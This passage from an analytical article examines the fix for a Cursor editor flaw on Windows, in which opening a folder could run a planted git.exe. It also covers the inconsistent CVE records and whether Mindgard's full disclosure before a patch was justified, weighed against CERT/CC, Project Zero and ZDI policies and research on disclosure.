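The editor still has to find Git once, and a careless search could find a planted copy. Cursor says it rejects any copy inside the working directory or in a folder above it. For example, if the working directory is `C:\work\demo`, the editor should refuse a git.exe in that folder, in any folder inside it, or in `C:\work`. The folders above matter because developers sometimes open only part of a downloaded project, in which case the parent folder came from the same untrusted source. Cursor does not explain what else its validation involves.

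Cursor's changes resemble the two corrections the Go team made to its own software. The changes also closely match what Mindgard called the accepted fix in its July reply to Cursor, which was to find Git at a trusted absolute path and exclude the workspace from the search. Mindgard added that Git for Windows already does not search the current directory for this reason.

The fix removes the cause of the flaw, so Cursor no longer runs a git.exe planted in a folder, whether or not the user trusts that folder. Workspace Trust could at best have limited exposure until the user trusted the folder. The fix also protects everyone who installs the update, including people who have never heard of the Workspace Trust setting.

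Updating Cursor stops this attack but does not make every untrusted repository safe to open, so Workspace Trust is still useful. For example, the new search for Git does not stop the tasks that Oasis Security had shown running when a developer opened a folder. In the forum thread where a customer asked about the fix, Cursor called Workspace Trust "the broader control for working with untrusted repositories".

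The evidence that the fix works is Cursor's own statement and the same customer's test, in which a planted git.exe did not run on a recent build. No outside researcher appears to have published a test of 3.13.25. Mindgard has not announced a retest, and in mid-November its original post still included advice for individual users to open untrusted repositories in a disposable environment "until the IDE is patched".

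### What about the command-line tool?

Cursor's description of the repair covers only "IDE operations". An IDE, or integrated development environment, is a code editor with other development tools built in. Cursor does not define the phrase further, and neither the August note nor the forum reply mentions the separate command-line tool.

Cymulate had reported in February that the command-line tool could also run a planted program, but Cursor closed that report as Informative and has not announced a fix since. According to Mascellino, the command-line build that Cursor released on July 23 dealt with a different flaw, which Manifold had reported. Companies that use the command-line tool on Windows therefore can't rely on the August note and should ask Cursor whether the tool has the same protection.

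### When did version 3.13.25 come out?

Cursor's note gives no release date for 3.13.25, but an outside record exists. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor IDE* (2026) follows the editor's releases on two tracks, "latest", which receives new builds first, and "stable". The site recorded these versions in the weeks around the disclosure:

| Date | Stable | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| July 15 | 3.11.25 | 3.11.25 |
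| July 27 | 3.13.21 | 3.13.21 |
| July 29 | 3.13.25 | 3.13.25 |
| July 31 | 3.14.7 | 3.14.7 |
| August 13 | 3.15.19 | 3.16.13 |

Each part of a version number counts separately, so 3.13.25 is newer than 3.2.16, the version Mindgard tested in April.

Version 3.13.25 reached users 13 to 15 days after Mindgard published its findings and at least 224 days after Mindgard first reported the flaw privately. Anyone who kept the editor up to date was probably protected before Cursor announced the fix.

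Cursor said users should have version 3.13.25 or newer, but it did not say that 3.13.25 was the first safe version. It probably was, because Cursor was recommending it as the minimum in August, after the stable track had moved to 3.14.7 on July 31, according to Tech Dev Notes. If Cursor had only wanted people on the current release, it would have named a later version. Cursor may also have chosen a cautious minimum, in which case some slightly earlier builds would be safe.

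### The reports of a fix on July 13

The timing of the patch matters because Mindgard justified publishing by saying that users had no fix. Ofonagoro wrote on July 28 that Cursor had patched the flaw "just before" the disclosure. Forkast, citing the outlet Tech Times, reported that Cursor silently applied a patch on July 13.

These reports probably come from the Cursor spokesperson's statement to Dark Reading. Some outlets changed "addressing" in that statement to "addressed", and the customer on Cursor's forum, who had read the altered wording, reasonably took it to mean that Cursor had changed the code.

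The release history fits the original wording better. The stable track was still on version 3.11 in mid-July, so a fix that reached stable users on July 13 would have been in a 3.11 build. In that case, Cursor would have had little reason to tell users in August that they needed 3.13.25.

Cursor's behavior that week is also evidence against the earlier date. Its July 15 forum post didn't mention a fix, though mentioning one would have answered most of the criticism. The Hacker News asked Cursor to name any release that fixed the flaw, and Cursor did not answer that question.

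The Hacker News reported on July 15 that there was "still no patch", and Mindgard wrote later in July that Cursor had not released a fix. Both were probably right, though neither cited a test of a version newer than 3.2.16. Their statements show that Cursor had not announced a fix, but they don't rule out a silent one.

Engineers may have been working on the fix, or even have finished it, by July 13. That would reconcile some of the reports, but users can't install an unreleased fix. Ofonagoro's July 28 article may have been correct that a patch existed that day, since version 3.13.25 came out in a two-day window that includes July 28. Its claim that the patch preceded the disclosure is much harder to believe.

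### A customer asks for an advisory

One Cursor customer's security team suspended use of the editor when the news broke, because press coverage made the flaw sound unresolved and there was no vendor statement to check it against. The customer wanted to keep using Cursor but had nothing official to show the people who had to approve it. The customer wrote on Cursor's forum that most security reviews won't accept news articles in place of a vendor statement.

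The customer asked for an official page that the company could cite, such as a security advisory, a changelog entry naming the fixed version, or a public GitHub issue. The customer also asked where Cursor would publish such fixes in future.

Cursor first replied with a link to its July statement, which did not yet mention a fix. The customer wrote back to ask whether the search for Git had changed or whether Workspace Trust was the only protection. If the search had changed, the customer only had to update the editor. Otherwise, administrators would have to turn on Workspace Trust on every computer and accept the loss of AI features in restricted mode.

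Cursor answered that the search itself had changed and that it had updated the July post to say so. It promised to work on how it communicates such issues, but did not say whether the forum's announcements section was the right place to watch.

The updated post is the closest thing to an advisory that Cursor appears to have published for this flaw. It names a version to install and describes the fix in more detail than many advisories do, but it gives no CVE number, severity rating, range of affected versions or exact date. Its title, *Addressing the recent Mindgard report*, means little to an administrator who knows the flaw only as CVE-2026-63093. The note about the fix also appears below the original July text, which still describes the report as out of scope.

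Cursor published a much fuller notice on its company blog on October 29, the day it identified a different security problem. *Security notice* warned that Cursor's marketplace for editor extensions had contained a malicious version of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It named the exact version, estimated that at most 5,000 users were affected, and explained how to check and clean a computer. That incident was more urgent because the malicious extension was already available to users, while no attack through the git.exe flaw is known. Even so, a short notice in the same format would have given the forum customer what they asked for.

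### What the CVE record tells a scanner

Vulnerability scanners need to know which versions of a program are affected, and they normally get this from the vendor's advisory. Intruder, a vulnerability-scanning company, reproduces an entry for the Git hooks flaw that Cursor fixed in February. The entry lists versions before 2.5 as affected and 2.5 as the fixed version, which a scanner can use directly.

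The record for the git.exe flaw was much less useful. VulnCheck last changed it on July 28, before Cursor announced the fix. On August 23 it still listed no fixed version and did not link to Cursor's post. On September 6, the copy held by Croatia's national computer emergency response team also described only version 3.2.16.

The record is also inconsistent about which versions are vulnerable. One field, which identifies products for automatic matching, lists only version 3.2.16. Another sets the default status to "affected", which in the CVE format applies to every version the record doesn't list. A scanner could therefore miss vulnerable versions or flag safe ones, depending on which field it reads. VulnCheck's separate notice differs from both fields. The table compares all three for the version Mindgard tested, the stable version on the day after publication, and the version Cursor recommends.

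| Source | 3.2.16 | 3.11.25 | 3.13.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE record, product list | Affected | Not listed | Not listed |
| CVE record, default status | Affected | Affected | Affected |
| VulnCheck's notice | Affected | Not listed | Not listed |
| Cursor's August note | Needs updating | Needs updating | Fixed |

Only Cursor's note separates the last two versions, and it is a forum post that scanners are unlikely to read.

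Other services have repeated the confusion. Mindgard demonstrated the vulnerability in version 3.2.16, but Action1's *CVE-2026-63093 – Cursor*, a page from a company that sells software for managing updates, states that this version "addresses" it. An administrator who trusted the page could install a vulnerable version to fix the problem.

The security feed HOL Guard avoids that mistake but is little help. It advises readers to consult the "upstream advisory" and apply the vendor's update "when one is available", and it has not matched the flaw to a software package. Cursor could correct much of this by publishing an advisory that lists the affected versions and the fixed version, and asking VulnCheck to add both to the record.

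## Was Mindgard right to publish before a fix?

Mindgard had good reason to publish something by July 2026. It had waited longer than the main published deadlines require, and Cursor had given it no sign of a fix. Publishing every detail at once is harder to defend, because almost anyone who read the post could use the flaw, and Mindgard lists no attempt to involve an outside coordinator first.

### Mindgard's argument

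The reasoning in Mindgard's July 14 post comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People who used Cursor on Windows were exposed, and Cursor kept releasing versions without a fix.
2. Cursor had stopped answering, so further private messages were unlikely to help.
3. Keeping the flaw secret did not protect anyone.
4. Users who knew the details could protect themselves.
5. Therefore, Mindgard should publish the details.

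Mindgard had solid grounds for saying that users were exposed and that Cursor had stopped communicating. Mindgard last tested the vulnerability in April, but Cursor had announced no fix since then.

Mindgard's claim about secrecy is too strong. If no attacker knew of the flaw, secrecy was protecting every Windows user of Cursor, and Mindgard offered no evidence that an attacker knew. It could have argued instead that the flaw was unlikely to stay secret. Cymulate had found the same weakness in Cursor's command-line tool by February and described it publicly on June 4. Anyone who read that report could have checked whether Cursor's editor had the weakness too.

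AI also makes such secrets harder to keep. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced new rules for Project Zero, the Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. One reason was that language models make it more likely that several parties, including malicious ones, will find the same bug. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also reports that different people are finding the same flaws more often, though neither source gives a rate.

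Mindgard was right that some users could act on the details. At least one company suspended its use of Cursor. Administrators needed the planted file's name and location to write a blocking rule, and careful developers needed the name to know what to look for. But Mindgard's main advice to individuals was to open strangers' repositories in a disposable machine, which works even if they don't know the file's name or location.

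### The danger of publishing a simple flaw

Project Zero also publishes unfixed flaws, but its reasons for thinking this is safe don't apply well here. Google Project Zero (2019) argues that its few such disclosures have a "neutral short-term effect on attacker capability". Project Zero usually publishes one of the several flaws an attack would need, so attackers still have a lot of work to do, and those who can do it could usually find another flaw anyway.

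According to Project Zero, attackers who wait for published flaws prefer the ones that need little extra work, such as design flaws and logic bugs. The git.exe flaw was of this kind. Anyone who knew about it could exploit it with almost no skill, so Mindgard's post helped people who could not have found it themselves.

Many of the people at risk probably never saw the warning. Mindgard had no way to contact Cursor's users, while Cursor could have emailed them. Attackers and company security teams follow security news, but a student who tries out strangers' code may not. Nobody has published how many Windows users heard about the flaw before the fixed version came out two weeks later.

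### Would a warning with fewer details have been better?

The Zero Day Initiative, which Mindgard's Aaron Portnoy once ran, publishes less in such cases. Its *Disclosure Policy* calls for "a limited advisory including mitigation" if a vendor misses the deadline and has no reasonable explanation.

Portnoy knew this approach well. When ZDI introduced it with a six-month deadline, CRN's *HP's Zero Day Initiative Gives Vendors Patching Deadline* quoted him as saying that vendors had left about 120 of ZDI's reports unfixed, some for up to three years.

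Mindgard could have published a limited advisory warning that opening an untrusted folder in Cursor on Windows might run an attacker's program, and recommending a disposable machine. Individual users would have had the same main protection, but companies would not have had the blocking rule.

If Mindgard had published only a vague warning, a competent attacker could probably have guessed the rest, because Cymulate had already connected Cursor with planted programs. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* has a section titled "Releasing Partial Information Can Help Adversaries". Cursor could also have dismissed a vague warning more easily, since outsiders couldn't have checked it. Withholding the details would probably have delayed less capable attackers, but only for a short time.

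Mindgard might have done more good by publishing a notice much earlier, without technical details. In July 2025, Project Zero began a trial of announcing each report within about a week (Willis, 2025). Each announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Project Zero thinks this information is of little use to attackers, since all complex software has flaws.

Mindgard could have published such a notice in February, when Cursor ignored its first request for an update. Cursor's customers could then have asked the company about the report five months sooner. Mindgard's LinkedIn post in January was the nearest equivalent, but Mindgard wrote it to find a contact at Cursor.

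### Did Mindgard ask a coordinating body for help?

There is no public sign that Mindgard contacted a coordinating body. Mindgard wrote that it had tried "every available channel", but its timeline lists only Cursor, LinkedIn and HackerOne. It may have contacted such a body without listing it, though including the attempt would have strengthened its case.

The obvious choice was the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organization that passes researchers' reports to vendors and publishes them. CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process* says that when a vendor stops responding, some researchers give it notice and then publish, but that they can instead ask CERT/CC for help reaching the vendor.

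CERT/CC sometimes declines cases and could have declined this one. The terms of Cursor's private bounty program are not public, and they may also have barred Mindgard from sharing the report with a third party. But asking CERT/CC whether it could help would have taken Mindgard little effort. Under its policy, Anthropic aims to contact an outside coordinator when a software maintainer hasn't answered its first report after 30 days, and it will cut that wait to 15 days in January 2027.

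CERT/CC normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report, whether or not the vendor has a patch, so people who think Mindgard should have gone to CERT/CC can't also object to publication before a fix. If Mindgard had reported the vulnerability to CERT/CC on March 17, the day it wrote directly to Cursor's security chief, the 45 days would have ended on May 1. CERT/CC would have told Cursor its publication plans and might have agreed to a later date, but only if Cursor had answered.

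### How long do other researchers wait?

Mindgard published 211 days after its first email to Cursor, and 175 days after HackerOne confirmed that Cursor had the report. The table shows when the deadlines in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* and ZDI's policy would have expired, counting from the first email and from HackerOne's confirmation.

| Organization | Deadline | From December 15 | From January 20 | If the vendor is silent |
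|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | January 29 | March 6 | Publishes anyway, though it may change the date or decline to publish |
| Project Zero (rule in July 2026) | 90 days | March 15 | April 20 | Publishes the technical details |
| ZDI | 120 days | April 14 | May 20 | Publishes a limited advisory with protective advice |

Even counting from the later date, all three deadlines had passed by May 20, eight weeks before Mindgard published. HackerOne's last-resort rule set a longer wait of 180 days, which Mindgard met exactly if the count starts when it submitted the report to HackerOne.

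ZDI has a separate rule for vendors that don't answer. It tries to contact them again after five business days, may ask an intermediary for help after another five, and can publish 15 business days after its first attempt. Under that rule, ZDI could have published the Cursor flaw around January 7, a week before Cursor's security chief replied.

Some policies also let researchers publish without waiting when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw. In that case, Project Zero publishes the technical details along with its assessment of the vendor's response, and under VulnCheck's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* the usual 120 days may no longer apply. Cursor said publicly in July that the report was out of scope, which was not quite a refusal to fix the flaw. But if Cursor had told Mindgard in January that it planned no fix, a researcher following either policy could have published then.

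Mindgard handled its own deadline less well. A deadline can only hurry a vendor that knows about it. Project Zero states the deadline in its first report, so the vendor knows from the start how long it has. Mindgard's timeline does not mention publication until June 1, day 168, and then only in a message to HackerOne.

Researchers are now shortening their disclosure deadlines. On November 13, 2026, Project Zero announced that it would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. That period will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for others, down from 90. VulnCheck's score for the Cursor flaw would put it in Anthropic's 30-day group.

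Shorter deadlines have drawbacks. Vendors told Project Zero that they might fix the flaws it reported before more severe ones that came without a deadline, or give up on deadlines they could not meet. CERT/CC considers even 45 days "a pretty tough deadline" for a large organization and doubts that a shorter one would help. These objections matter when a flaw is hard to fix, but Cursor had left a reproduced report unanswered for almost six months.

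### Does publication make vendors fix flaws faster?

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and their colleagues did much of the early research on disclosure. In a theoretical study from 2004, they concluded that a well-chosen deadline was better for society than permanent secrecy or instant publication because it pushed vendors to finish a patch in time. In 2005, Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used data from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus to test how disclosure affected vendors. They found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, according to *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006).

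Vendors also patched faster when CERT/CC disclosed the flaw, which is another reason to think Mindgard should have asked for its help.

A later analysis makes the size of the effect less certain. The Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) used the same team's data on flaws from 2001 to 2003. In the raw data, vendors took longer to patch public flaws than privately reported ones. The blog suggests that researchers tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that patches took 35% longer under private disclosure, or 63% longer in an updated model.

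Those percentages are probably wrong. The blog used a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the chance that a patch will appear at any given moment. A positive coefficient normally means that patches appear sooner. The blog's average coefficient for private disclosure is 0.3, and e^0.3 is about 1.35, so private reports were about 35% more likely to produce a patch at any given moment, the opposite of the blog's conclusion. By the blog's own account, the model also fits the data poorly, so it's weak evidence in either direction.

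Organizations that set disclosure deadlines report faster fixes. Before setting deadlines, Google's researchers let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline, including any extension, for 95.5% of the flaws that Google's Project Zero reported under its 90-day policy. One vendor responded 40% faster over seven years. Zero Day Initiative's *New Disclosure Timelines for Bugs from Faulty Patches* says that cutting the deadline from 180 to 120 days helped shorten vendors' repair times.

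Neither organization had a comparison group, and vendors may have become faster for other reasons. Vendors usually fixed flaws before the deadline, so the results come mostly from the threat of publication rather than publication itself. Cursor is not known to have received such a threat before June, if it received one at all.

### Does publication lead to more attacks?

The 2006 study is one of the few attempts to measure this directly. Arora and colleagues looked at how often attackers tried to use a flaw while it was secret, after someone published it, and after the vendor released a patch.

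The researchers used 14 honeypots, which are computers that do no real work, so nearly all traffic reaching them is suspicious. They picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and checked the traffic for known signs of an attack on each one. They did this in nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003.

They then estimated the effect of disclosure in two ways. They compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on flaws that were still secret, and they ran a regression that controlled for time, location and lasting differences between flaws. The results below are changes in the number of attacks per computer per day.

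| Event | Comparison of changes | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw without a patch | +0.74 | +0.11 |
| Releasing a patch for a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.17 |
| Publishing a flaw together with its patch | +0.25 | +0.28 |

Both methods indicate that publication without a patch increased attacks, but their estimates differ almost sevenfold. The larger estimate is fragile because it averages eight comparisons between neighboring periods, and only the first three (2.58, 1.66 and 1.87) were large. The other five were close to zero or slightly negative. The 2.58 came mostly from a drop in attacks on the secret flaws, which made the published ones look worse by comparison. Only 44 of the 328 flaws were attacked, so a few of them could easily have shaped the results.

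The study also found that the first attack came an average of 40 days after publication if there was no patch, and 16 days if there was one. The researchers inferred that patches help attackers by showing them what was wrong. An attacker who had read Mindgard's post didn't need that help, so Cursor's users could not count on having 40 days before the first attack.

The attack rates themselves don't apply to Cursor. A honeypot receives attacks over the network, but attackers could exploit the git.exe flaw only if someone opened a folder. They had to attract victims to a repository, and publishing the flaw did not make that easier.

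Later studies also found that attacks increased after disclosure. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that Bilge and Dumitraş examined records from 11 million computers and found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. These attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks grew by as much as 100,000 times. The result supports both sides of the argument, since attackers had used the flaws for months without users knowing, but attacked far more once the flaws were public. The study covers only flaws that attackers were already using, and there is no evidence that they were using the Cursor flaw before Mindgard disclosed it.

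Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* (2020) examined 473 flaws disclosed in 2019 that attackers later exploited. When researchers published attack code before a patch existed, attackers got an average head start of 47 days. Companies also took longer to deal with those flaws after the patch came out, so early publication did not seem to make them hurry.

Kenna, which sold software for managing vulnerabilities, acknowledged that published attack code may simply help security companies detect attacks that were already happening. The sample also leaves out every flaw that attackers ignored. Attackers ignore many flaws, including many with public attack code, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). They may have ignored the Cursor flaw too, since no attack using it is publicly known.

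The research suggests that full publication probably raised the short-term risk to Cursor's users, but not by how much. Weighing that risk against the harm from waiting longer is even harder. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks and found no public record in their data of when anyone had reported any of them to the vendor. Without those dates, researchers can't use such records to tell how often private reports go unanswered while attackers are exploiting the flaw.

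### Are AI-generated reports overloading bounty programs?

In its post, Mindgard asked whether bounty programs had become overloaded because of "increasingly competent models, such as Mythos", an Anthropic model, but gave no figures. People could use AI to write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, which vendors would have to check and reject. AI could also find more real flaws than vendors have time to fix.

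There is good evidence that AI is finding many more real flaws. Silvanovich wrote in November 2026 that Project Zero was finding several flaws a week in software where it had once found a few a year. Talking to each vendor about whether a bug was fixed was "quickly becoming unmanageable", so the team dropped that question from its publication rules.

Anthropic agrees on a pace with software maintainers before sending any project a large number of reports. It still had unpublished high- and critical-severity reports that were more than 90 days old, and in November it gave the affected maintainers another 30 days. It didn't say how many reports there were or whether overload was the cause of the delay.

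Project Zero and Anthropic send vulnerability reports, so they can describe the growing number of reports better than the work those reports create for recipients. HackerOne, which receives reports, now has an AI system do most first reviews. A heavy workload could be the reason, but a company might also do this just to save money.

Nothing public shows that overload caused Cursor's silence. HackerOne checked Mindgard's report and delivered it to Cursor within five days, so the report was not lost in HackerOne's queue. It could have been lost at Cursor, but Cursor has never said so, and the company was publishing advisories for other flaws during the same months.

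### Did publication bring about the fix?

Cursor answered publicly one day after Mindgard published. The version it now recommends came out about two weeks later, and Cursor announced the fix in August. According to Mindgard, Cursor had not replied once in the previous 175 days about a flaw that HackerOne had reproduced. This sudden change suggests that publication mattered.

This effect is also plausible. After publication, reporters asked Cursor for an explanation, and at least one customer stopped using the editor and asked for an official statement. Arora and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Telang and Wattal that found companies lose market value when someone discloses a flaw in their products. Cursor had more reason than most companies to avoid bad publicity, because its sale to SpaceX had not yet closed.

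But the order of events doesn't prove that publication caused the fix. Cursor's engineers may have started working on it before July 14, as the spokesperson's remark that the company was "addressing this" might suggest. HackerOne may have forwarded Mindgard's June notice to Cursor, in which case the threat of publication could have prompted the fix. Cymulate's report on June 4 could also have led someone at Cursor to look again at how the editor found Git.

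Two other cases make the cause harder to identify. While under public criticism in July, Cursor took three days to fix the flaw that Manifold had reported privately. Cymulate published its finding about Cursor's command-line tool, but Cursor has never announced a fix.

Mindgard's post probably made more difference to what customers learned than to the fix itself. Cursor published no advisory for the flaw Manifold reported, and it explained the git.exe fix in an update to a forum post written in response to Mindgard. If Mindgard had not published, Cursor might still have repaired the search for Git, but companies would probably not have known they needed the update.
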